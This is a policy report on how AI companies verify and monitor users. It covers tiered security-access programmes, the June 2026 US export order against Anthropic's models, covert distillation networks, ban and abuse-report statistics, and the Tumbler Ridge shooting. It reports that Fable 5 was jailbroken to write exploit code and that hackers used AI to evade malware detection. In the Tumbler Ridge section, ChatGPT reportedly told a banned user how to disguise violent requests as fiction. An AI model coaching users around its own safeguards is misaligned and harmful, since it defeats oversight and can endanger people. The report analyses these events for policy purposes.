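|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check; extra sign-in security |
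| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations only, with up to 75 users | Evidence of security work; staff background checks; company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Penetration testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only, with up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government |
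| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking that patches work | Organisations and individuals | For individuals, an ID check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations only | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Ordinary users of Claude can ask for help reviewing code or fixing known flaws without joining the programme. Anthropic asks for much more evidence when the work involves attacking systems. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or with a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services, and a recent client reference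 or redacted piece of work. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and the networks that transfer money between banks. Applicants must show that they have permission to test such systems and explain which tasks they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application "in collaboration with the US government", but its rules don't specify which agency is involved or whether the government can veto an applicant.

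No tier allows mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference, or anything the user says is for a malicious purpose. A team with Specialized Access could use Claude to test whether an intruder can reach a power grid's controls, but not to damage the grid. Approval does not change the safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

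Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the programme, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without retention. Amazon's Bedrock can't yet support human review of automated flags, which the programme requires by default, so only exempt organisations can join through Bedrock for now.

OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It added the Blue and Red tiers on August 10, SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). An organisation fills in a form and completes a business check through Persona. OpenAI then decides whether to approve it and for which tier. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that even after approval,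 the extra access stays off until the customer's administrator turns it on for particular users or projects.

All of Anthropic's tiers include the Mythos models, and a customer's tier determines which safeguards apply. OpenAI's tiers also determine which models a customer can use. Daybreak Blue makes some general models less likely to refuse security work, but GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, keeps its standard safeguards. Daybreak Red relaxes Astra's safeguards too and adds models built for security work. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-6 Cyber, in November, initially to only a small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Organisations with Daybreak Red still need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, in early December without a date for general release,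 according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026).

OpenAI is more flexible about retention. Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, but a customer can arrange it separately. To use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention, the customer generally has to turn on Private Safety Processing. By default, the customer must also register the internet addresses it will connect from.

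Both companies worry about stolen accounts as well as dishonest applicants. Since October 1, 2026, individuals with Daybreak access have needed a physical security key, so a thief with only their password can't get in. From December 15, Anthropic will require organisations with Defense Access to use sign-in methods that resist phishing, and will stop accepting long-lived API keys, the codes that let software connect to an account.

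Approved customers may not pass their access on to others. OpenAI limits Daybreak to a customer's internal security work and directs firms that want to serve outsiders to a separate partner programme. Anthropic lets an approved firm do security work for clients if it gets a second approval. In this managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished work that they have reviewed. If clients could type their own prompts, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would know who was using the model.

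## Can an AI company know who its users are?

A check on users might establish that a real person is behind an account, who that person is, or what they want the model for. A passport scan can help with the first two, but preventing misuse depends mainly on the person's purpose, which no document shows. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, even though every passport states it.

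### The order of June 12, 2026

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

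On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, which administers US export controls. The department now required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person lived, including its own foreign employees. The department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut off Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans.

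The company's reason was that the order took effect immediately and Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, points out that Anthropic doesn't ask for nationality at sign-up, and that location is a poor substitute. Users can disguise where they are, and a foreign engineer may be in San Francisco. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that many companies build the models into their own tools, so the person typing the request may be an employee or contractor whom Anthropic has never dealt with. To cut off only the users the order covered, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' staff too.

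The letter didn't explain the danger. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that officials told Anthropic they had acted because of the jailbreak. They feared it gave users the hacking abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another worry, that China might obtain or copy the model's abilities.

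Two weeks later, on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then a customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

### Could the response have been narrower?

That depends partly on what happened before the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and the company refused. If so, the government tried a narrower remedy first. But in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said Anthropic received no details and never refused to fix anything. Both accounts come from people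 with a side in the dispute.

They also disagree about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the same tasks. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, removing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report can repeat the test.

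To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier while working with the government. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. This fix changed the product's safeguards and did nothing to identify users. It also won't be the last, since Anthropic doubts that any provider can currently make a model that nobody can jailbreak.

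Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things the government might have controlled: the model's weights (its parameters), dangerous outputs, or all use of the running model. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would not have affected the public service, but it would have locked out some of Anthropic's foreign researchers, perhaps including people needed to fix the problem. Controlling dangerous outputs would have matched the government's stated concern more closely, but Anthropic would have had to rely on its filters, which the government didn't trust.

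Commerce could instead have limited its order to certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce barred all foreigners while citing a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China. Anthropic already refused service in those two countries. An order limited to the countries in the regulation would have let it keep serving everyone else, though some people there would still have gained access.

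With several weeks' notice, Anthropic might also have reopened Fable 5 to people who proved they were US citizens or permanent residents, since it could check passports through Persona, the company that handles its identity checks. Even then, a driving licence wouldn't have been enough, because foreigners living in the United States can hold one. And Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes in passing that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but on that Friday evening the company had no selective option it could have carried out in time.

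The letter of June 26 avoided the problem. Lutnick attached a list of named organisations and exempted them, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic didn't have to ask any of those employees for a passport, because the exemption depended on whether their employer was on the list. This is feasible with few customers, but not for a service open to the general public. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Anthropic's partner programme earlier that month, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

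### Thousands of accounts with one customer behind them

The fear of copying that Semafor reported is about distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic objects when a competitor does it covertly and on a large scale, usually through accounts opened under false names. In February 2026, Anthropic reported finding about 24,000 such accounts, which had had about 16 million exchanges with Claude.

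Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, over nine times the February total. These people used two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. The figures and the attribution are Anthropic's own, and it has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models. The figures also cover only the copying that Anthropic noticed.

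A stricter check at sign-up would have made this harder. OpenAI lets each ID verify only one organisation. If Anthropic applied a similar rule to every account, a copier would have to find thousands of ID documents. But the networks also used API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so some of their requests appeared to come from genuine customers.

Resellers make it even harder to identify users. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up a company with no visible link to itself that sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic believes MiniMax did this to collect the conversations for training. A check on that company could confirm that it existed without revealing who had set it up or who its customers were. If Martin bought his access from a reseller like this, Anthropic would see the reseller's account but not his name.

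Some users didn't know they were using Claude. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of camera footage that tracked a single person. Anthropic could hardly have asked this customer for identification, because the customer had no Anthropic account.

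Anthropic detected the accounts by their behaviour, though it describes its methods only in outline. It uses metadata (information about a request other than its text) and irregular activity to find accounts that belong to the same network. It then tries to attribute the network to an organisation so that it can act against all the accounts together. Separate classifiers flag requests that seem designed to extract the model's abilities. Alibaba's operation, for instance, attached the same instruction to each request, repetition that honest customers' varied work is unlikely to produce.

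The number of messages an account sends can be an unreliable clue to who is using it. At its peak, Alibaba's operation ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. Few people send that many messages, but a legitimate company's software might. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent five or six requests a day, about as many as an ordinary office worker might. Such an account would look suspicious only to someone who compared it with the others.

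For this kind of misuse, monitoring behaviour worked better than asking for names, although it caught the misuse late. Alibaba's operation completed 151 million exchanges, and Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train several of its models, which bans can't undo. Identity checks are still useful once behaviour has raised suspicion. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the account holder to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. This limits the burden to a small group of suspicious accounts and leaves most honest users alone. It also makes it harder for offenders to come back, but not much harder if they can get more documents or more stolen keys.

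### Checking customers at the cloud provider

A government could also require checks further up the supply chain, where there are fewer customers and each one spends a lot. Few developers own all the chips they need to train a large model, so many rent them from cloud providers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make these providers verify their largest AI customers, keep records, and report any that match a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could then have the provider refuse service. The paper also proposed a team in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, and agreements with other countries so that customers couldn't avoid it by going abroad.

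Their main argument for acting at this point is that a cloud provider can shut off a customer at any moment, whereas a seller can't take back a chip or control its use once it has left the country. The provider also knows how much computing each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour.

The scheme would apply only above a certain amount of computing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer rents 20,000 chips for 150 days and each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is 72 million chip-hours, or about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above a threshold of 10^26. If the developer split the chips evenly between two providers, each would see about 5.2 × 10^25 operations and neither would have to check. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with each other and with the government. They also want the government to revise the threshold regularly, since developers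 keep learning to train models with less computing.

They argue that the approach doesn't require sacrificing privacy, because providers already hold the usage figures. Providers do already hold those figures, but the argument is less convincing for the identity records and the reports to the government, which would be new.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule, which would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finished the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity check was based on a separate order, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

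One objection to such a rule is that a provider would have to check Americans too in order to find its foreign customers, a problem that arose in June 2026. Another is that US companies could lose business. Egan and Heim themselves oppose a blanket ban on Chinese use of US clouds, because it would shrink US companies' market share and push China to rely on its own clouds. An identity check is much milder, but some customers might still prefer a foreign provider that asks fewer questions. A determined customer could also pass the check by using a front company, as MiniMax's case suggests.

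The US government's legal power over cloud access is also unsettled. Commerce said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce authority over remote access to controlled technology, but the bill was still pending in Congress at the end of June. Commerce acted as if it already had that authority when it issued the Anthropic order.

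The cloud check would make little difference to most misuse even if it worked perfectly. Egan and Heim designed it for training frontier models and excluded the everyday running of finished ones. Martin needs only a few minutes of computing with a finished model, so if he ran an open-weight model on a rented chip, he would stay far below any threshold meant for developers. The scheme is better understood as a way to identify developers, so that they can't avoid their duties by staying unknown.

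### From identity to purpose

Even a large service can confirm that a customer exists, but stolen keys and front companies make the result easy to misread. The company can also establish exactly who a customer is if it has time or if there are few customers to check, as with the organisations on Lutnick's list. Neither check shows what the customer intends to do.

Anthropic's biology cases show how difficult it is to establish a user's purpose. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a virus that causes severe pain and fever, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic investigated further partly because the applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

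The investigators found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

In another case, a researcher used Claude to build a collection of venom toxins and a system for redesigning them. The researcher's stated goal was to develop new painkillers and antidepressants, but the same collection could have helped someone design a paralysing agent. Claude mostly complied, since Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably tell a user's intent in such technical work.

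Anthropic wants to reserve its most advanced biological capabilities for trusted users, whom it would judge partly by their institution and account history. It also wants to retain data so that it can spot misuse later. AI companies' access programmes for security researchers already work similarly. An employer, a professional record and a client's permission are much better evidence than a passport of what someone is likely to do, but they favour people at established institutions, and a respected laboratory can still do dangerous work. Companies can't ask for a comparable credential to prevent fraud, because the tasks involved, such as writing to a bookkeeper, don't require a licence.

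## How much misuse does user monitoring catch?

Nobody knows what share of misuse AI companies catch. To calculate it, a company would have to count the misusers it missed, but a fraudster who escapes notice looks like any other customer. Companies publish how many accounts they ban and how many reports they send to the authorities, and they sometimes describe individual cases. This evidence gives some idea of how often companies make mistakes in monitoring and how long they take to stop an offender.

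### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | – | – | – |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

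Bans rose almost eightfold in early 2026, and Anthropic (2026) gives no reason for the jump. For late 2024, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. The company now also bans people for breaching its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, but this doesn't explain the jump, because Anthropic (2026) already listed those grounds for late 2025, when the company banned only 1.45 million accounts. Nor do the networks that copied Claude's answers to train rival models, because the ones Anthropic has described used tens of thousands of accounts, not millions.

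Anthropic may have gained many users, started closing fake accounts in bulk, or enforced its location rule more strictly. Someone banned for asking Claude for a recipe from an unsupported country counts the same in the total as a fraudster like Martin. Without a breakdown by reason, outsiders can't tell how many of the 11.4 million banned accounts belonged to people who intended harm.

Judging by the appeals, Anthropic's bans seem to have become less accurate. The share of banned users who appealed was about 3.5% in both late 2025 and early 2026, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have become more lenient, but it seems more likely that the extra bans included more mistakes. If each reversal corrected a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in six months. The true number is probably higher, because some innocent users don't appeal.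 If the users who never appealed were innocent as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is almost certainly too high, since innocent users have more reason to appeal than guilty ones.

Even an accurate ban count wouldn't measure how much misuse the company prevented. One offender can lose hundreds of accounts, a ban may come after the damage is done, and the banned person may sign up again. The count can also rise because misuse has grown, detection has improved, or the filters are flagging more legitimate users by mistake.

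### Reports of child abuse images

The numbers are easier to interpret when the law defines the offence by the content itself. Both companies report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house for such reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079 in the same period. The difference is weak evidence of which company monitors better, because it also depends on how many people use each service and what they upload.

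Hash matching produced 12,614 of Anthropic's reports. It compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. A match is strong evidence because possessing the image is a crime whatever the user planned to do with it. Hash matching can't find uncatalogued images, so Anthropic also uses a classifier for new material, which produced another 2,018 reports.

Anthropic reported only 421 pieces of content in late 2024, when it described using hash matching alone. It now counts reports instead of pieces of content, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable. Still, the new classifier accounts for only a small part of the increase. Most of the increase came from known images, which suggests that more people were uploading them or that Anthropic was checking more uploads.

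No such catalogue exists for scam letters or plans for violence. A classifier has to judge these from the words and the context, and it makes more mistakes.

### What 832 banned hackers were doing

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the most detailed public study of banned users, and it covers hacking. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic, the researchers' employer, banned between March 2025 and March 2026 after automated safeguards and human investigators found them. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail about the user's activity to analyse, so the sample isn't representative even of the hackers Anthropic banned. It is also tiny compared with the 1.45 million accounts that Anthropic banned for all reasons in the second half of 2025 alone.

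For each account, they summarised what the user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations. Most users wanted help preparing an attack, and 560 of the 832 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

The researchers then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and how much damage the activity did or could do. They didn't multiply the components because a zero for any one would make the whole score zero. Someone who had built working malware but hadn't yet used it, for example, would score zero for damage and so zero overall. The score helps identify which cases deserve attention, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

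The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, partly because the hackers did more work inside networks they had already entered. For example, searches for user accounts on a victim's system became more common, while malware development became less common. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may also have contributed. The choice of accounts could also have raised the share if investigators kept fuller records of serious cases later in the year. The increase is therefore good evidence that the hackers Anthropic caught were more dangerous, but weaker evidence that hackers in general were.

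The study's most useful finding for monitoring is that the number of techniques a hacker uses is a poor guide to the danger. The highest-scoring account holder ran an espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure in several countries, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. This hacker used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users. The hacker was more dangerous because they had built software around Claude that let it carry out many stages of an attack by itself. A monitor that only counted suspicious techniques would have treated this case as ordinary. Anthropic says it is now developing ways to detect such automation, but the study can't show how many similar operations went undetected.

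### How long offenders operate before a ban

Monitoring can catch an offender too late to protect the victims. In its threat report of September 2026, Anthropic describes hackers it linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. The hackers stole an API key from one victim's software supplier and used it for roughly three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed another company and continued their attack on a non-profit organisation.

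The same group of hackers often needed only hours. In one case they used a single stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A review that takes two days would have been too slow for those victims. Against attacks this fast, live filters have to stop the request, and reviewing stored conversations mainly protects later victims.

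Anthropic's report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, they can't be used to estimate an average time to detection, but they show that serious operations could make substantial progress before Anthropic intervened. Hackers whom Anthropic associates with Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. They also used AI to check whether security products recognised their malware and to rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it.

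Anthropic found no hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and credits this to their additional safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but Fable had been available to the public for only about two months of the period, so hackers had less time to misuse it and investigators had less time to notice.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

When offences are rare, monitoring can flag more innocent users than guilty ones, a problem that a good classifier reduces but doesn't remove. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 100 million accounts and its classifier flags 90% of guilty users and 0.1% of innocent ones. The share of flagged users who are guilty depends heavily on how many guilty users there are.

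| | 1 in 10,000 users is malicious | 1 in a million is planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty users | 10,000 | 100 |
| Guilty users flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
| Innocent users flagged | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Share of flagged users who are guilty | about 8% | about 0.09% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns, but there are so many innocent users that even a small error rate produces about 100,000 false positives. When 1 in 10,000 users is malicious, about 11 of every 12 flagged users are innocent. When the company looks for people planning violence, it flags about 1,100 innocent people for each guilty one.

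These flags are still useful, because a flagged user is roughly 900 times as likely to be planning violence as a user chosen at random. But a flag alone is far too weak as evidence to justify calling the police, so a person has to read the conversation. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each account, finding one real case takes about 185 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. A reviewer who has dismissed a thousand false alarms may well dismiss the next flag too quickly.

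Review also leaves many false positives. Suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of the genuine cases and mistakenly report 1% of the innocent users. They would report to the police 81 people who are planning violence and about 1,000 who aren't, so only about 1 in 13 reports would be right. For half of the reports to be right, they could report no more than 81 of the 100,000 innocent users, an error rate below 0.1%. They could reach that rate by reporting only explicit plans, but they would then miss people who had been less explicit.

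The company can tolerate more errors when the consequences are mild. Refusing one request annoys an innocent user, who can usually rephrase it. A ban does more harm but can be reversed, while a police visit is much harder to undo.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police. Its automated system had flagged the account after the user described scenarios involving gun violence. The system labeled it "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit covered in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The company sent the account to human reviewers. Mother Jones (2026) reported that some staff wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody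 outside the company.

The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, opened a second account. In September 2026, Mother Jones journalist Mark Follman published details of the conversations after reading large parts of them. According to Follman, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about the ban, and it explained what had triggered the ban and suggested presenting violent content as fictional or hypothetical. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that ChatGPT sometimes refused later requests but often complied when Van Rootselaar repeated or reworded them. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described another media report alleging that ChatGPT gave advice on 3D-printed weapons accessories.

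On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured.

Two weeks later, Canadian ministers met OpenAI and warned that they would change the law if the company didn't find better ways to alert the police, The Logic reported. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), replied in a letter on February 26 that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. She wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a danger without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

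The letter dates this work to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting. If so, it could have applied the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, a much smaller group to review than all its users, but nothing in the letter suggests that it did.

O'Leary also acknowledged that OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return hadn't found the second account. The company discovered it only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI promised to improve this system, set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, and periodically reassess the thresholds for its automated flags. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI hadn't alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

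The original classifier and the process for passing its flag to a person therefore both worked. OpenAI failed to act on the warning outside its own service, and then lost track of the user. The ban may have made matters worse, since Van Rootselaar learned from it that someone had noticed and had a reason to disguise later requests. Follman has asked whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account, but the company hasn't answered.

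Victims' families have sued OpenAI in California. British Columbia filed its own suit there on September 21, alleging that reviewers recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province argues. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that no court has tested these allegations. A report would have given the police eight months to act, but they would still have had to decide whether the conversations justified a visit, a search or no action. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims. It wants the cases tried in British Columbia because they involve the province's policing, mental-health care and gun regulation.

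Outsiders still can't judge how clear the warning was in June 2025, because OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the shooter's conversations with its chatbot. The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company in September to produce documents about those conversations and its practices, but OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

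### Should companies have to call the police?

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants standards for all AI companies across Canada, with "clear reporting thresholds" for serious and credible risks, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). Sharma argues that self-regulation isn't working and that wealthy companies shouldn't decide what is safe, CFJC Today reported. In Tumbler Ridge, only the company had the warning, and it applied its own rule, which it could change at any time. A legal duty would set the same minimum standard for every company and let a court decide afterwards whether the company had met it.

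Companies already make these reports voluntarily. OpenAI said on October 30 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that it gave no baseline for comparison. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, 200 referrals in three months is a small number, and police forces in several countries could handle it. The total doesn't show whether OpenAI reported the right people. To show that, the company would need to publish how many referrals led the police to a real threat. Its first Community Safety Report, due in 2027, would be a good place for that figure, though Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) describes only the plan to publish the report.

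Anthropic reported two users to the police within six weeks in 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) objects that the company had published no threshold for doing so. One user, in San Francisco, claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The other, in Florida, threatened to attack a sheriff's office and later wrote that she had a new gun. The San Francisco man told a newspaper he had been joking, and the police had not arrested or charged him when the newspaper published its report. If he was joking, the conversation may not have shown it. Anthropic also took from Friday afternoon until Tuesday morning to contact the police, which is slow if the threat was real.

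The main argument against a duty to report is that it would flood the police with false alarms. Companies would report whenever they were unsure if the law punished them for staying silent but not for reporting innocent people. In the invented example, reporting every flagged user would give the police about 100,000 names, and only 90 of those people would be planning violence. Officers searching a list that long may overlook a threat they would have noticed on a shorter one. The people wrongly reported might include novelists, worried parents, and people who describe violent thoughts because they want help controlling them.

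Supporters can cite the duty to report child abuse images, which already produces more than 100,000 reports from OpenAI every six months. But while an image that matches a known file is itself evidence of a crime, a violent conversation often isn't, so the police have to investigate whether the person means it.

The flood argument is decisive against a duty to report every flag, but much weaker against a duty to report only cases that a trained reviewer considers credible, which would produce about 1,000 reports in the same example. Lawmakers would still have to choose the threshold, and Tumbler Ridge shows how hard that is. A law requiring reports only of credible and imminent plans might have changed nothing, because OpenAI believed that the account didn't meet that standard. A lower threshold would have covered the account, along with an unknown number of people who would never have hurt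 anyone. OpenAI could help by applying its old and new rules to past cases and publishing how many more users it would have reported under the new one.

A company can also respond without involving the police. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and would be more cautious when recent conversations contained warning signs. It also plans to let the chatbot end conversations with people who seem fixated on violence. Mistakes of this kind harm innocent users much less than mistaken police reports do, so the company can act on weaker evidence. But these measures don't stop someone who already has a weapon and a plan.

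### The law in December 2026

Canada has not yet adopted the duty that Sharma wants. When the Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-34 in June, it said existing law required very little of online services before harm occurred. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), the bill would impose a duty to act "responsibly" on the companies behind AI chatbots. It would also require companies to disclose their reporting thresholds, which would let the public compare OpenAI's rule with Anthropic's, but a company could publish a very high threshold and still comply.

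In early December, a House of Commons committee was considering the bill, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge in defending it. But the main disputes are over an age limit for social media accounts and the definition of hateful content, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so a reporting duty is unlikely to enter the bill unless Miller supports it.

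A mandatory duty would also raise a constitutional question. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an official statement on how the bill affects Canadians' rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. The constitution requires a law that authorises a search to intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. A court might apply that test strictly if the state required companies to scan private conversations and send the results to the police, because the companies would then look more like agents of the state.

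In a request made public in September, Sharma also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Parliament would have to pass such a change, whereas the California lawsuits could affect companies sooner. If a court holds that OpenAI was negligent because it didn't call the police, other AI companies will have a strong financial reason to report similar users, even without a new law.

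## What does monitoring cost in privacy and access?

The harms of monitoring fall mostly on innocent users. Once a company stores their conversations and identity documents, police, opposing lawyers and thieves can all try to get them. Monitoring may also discourage people from asking sensitive questions and prevent some from using the service.

### Government requests for user data

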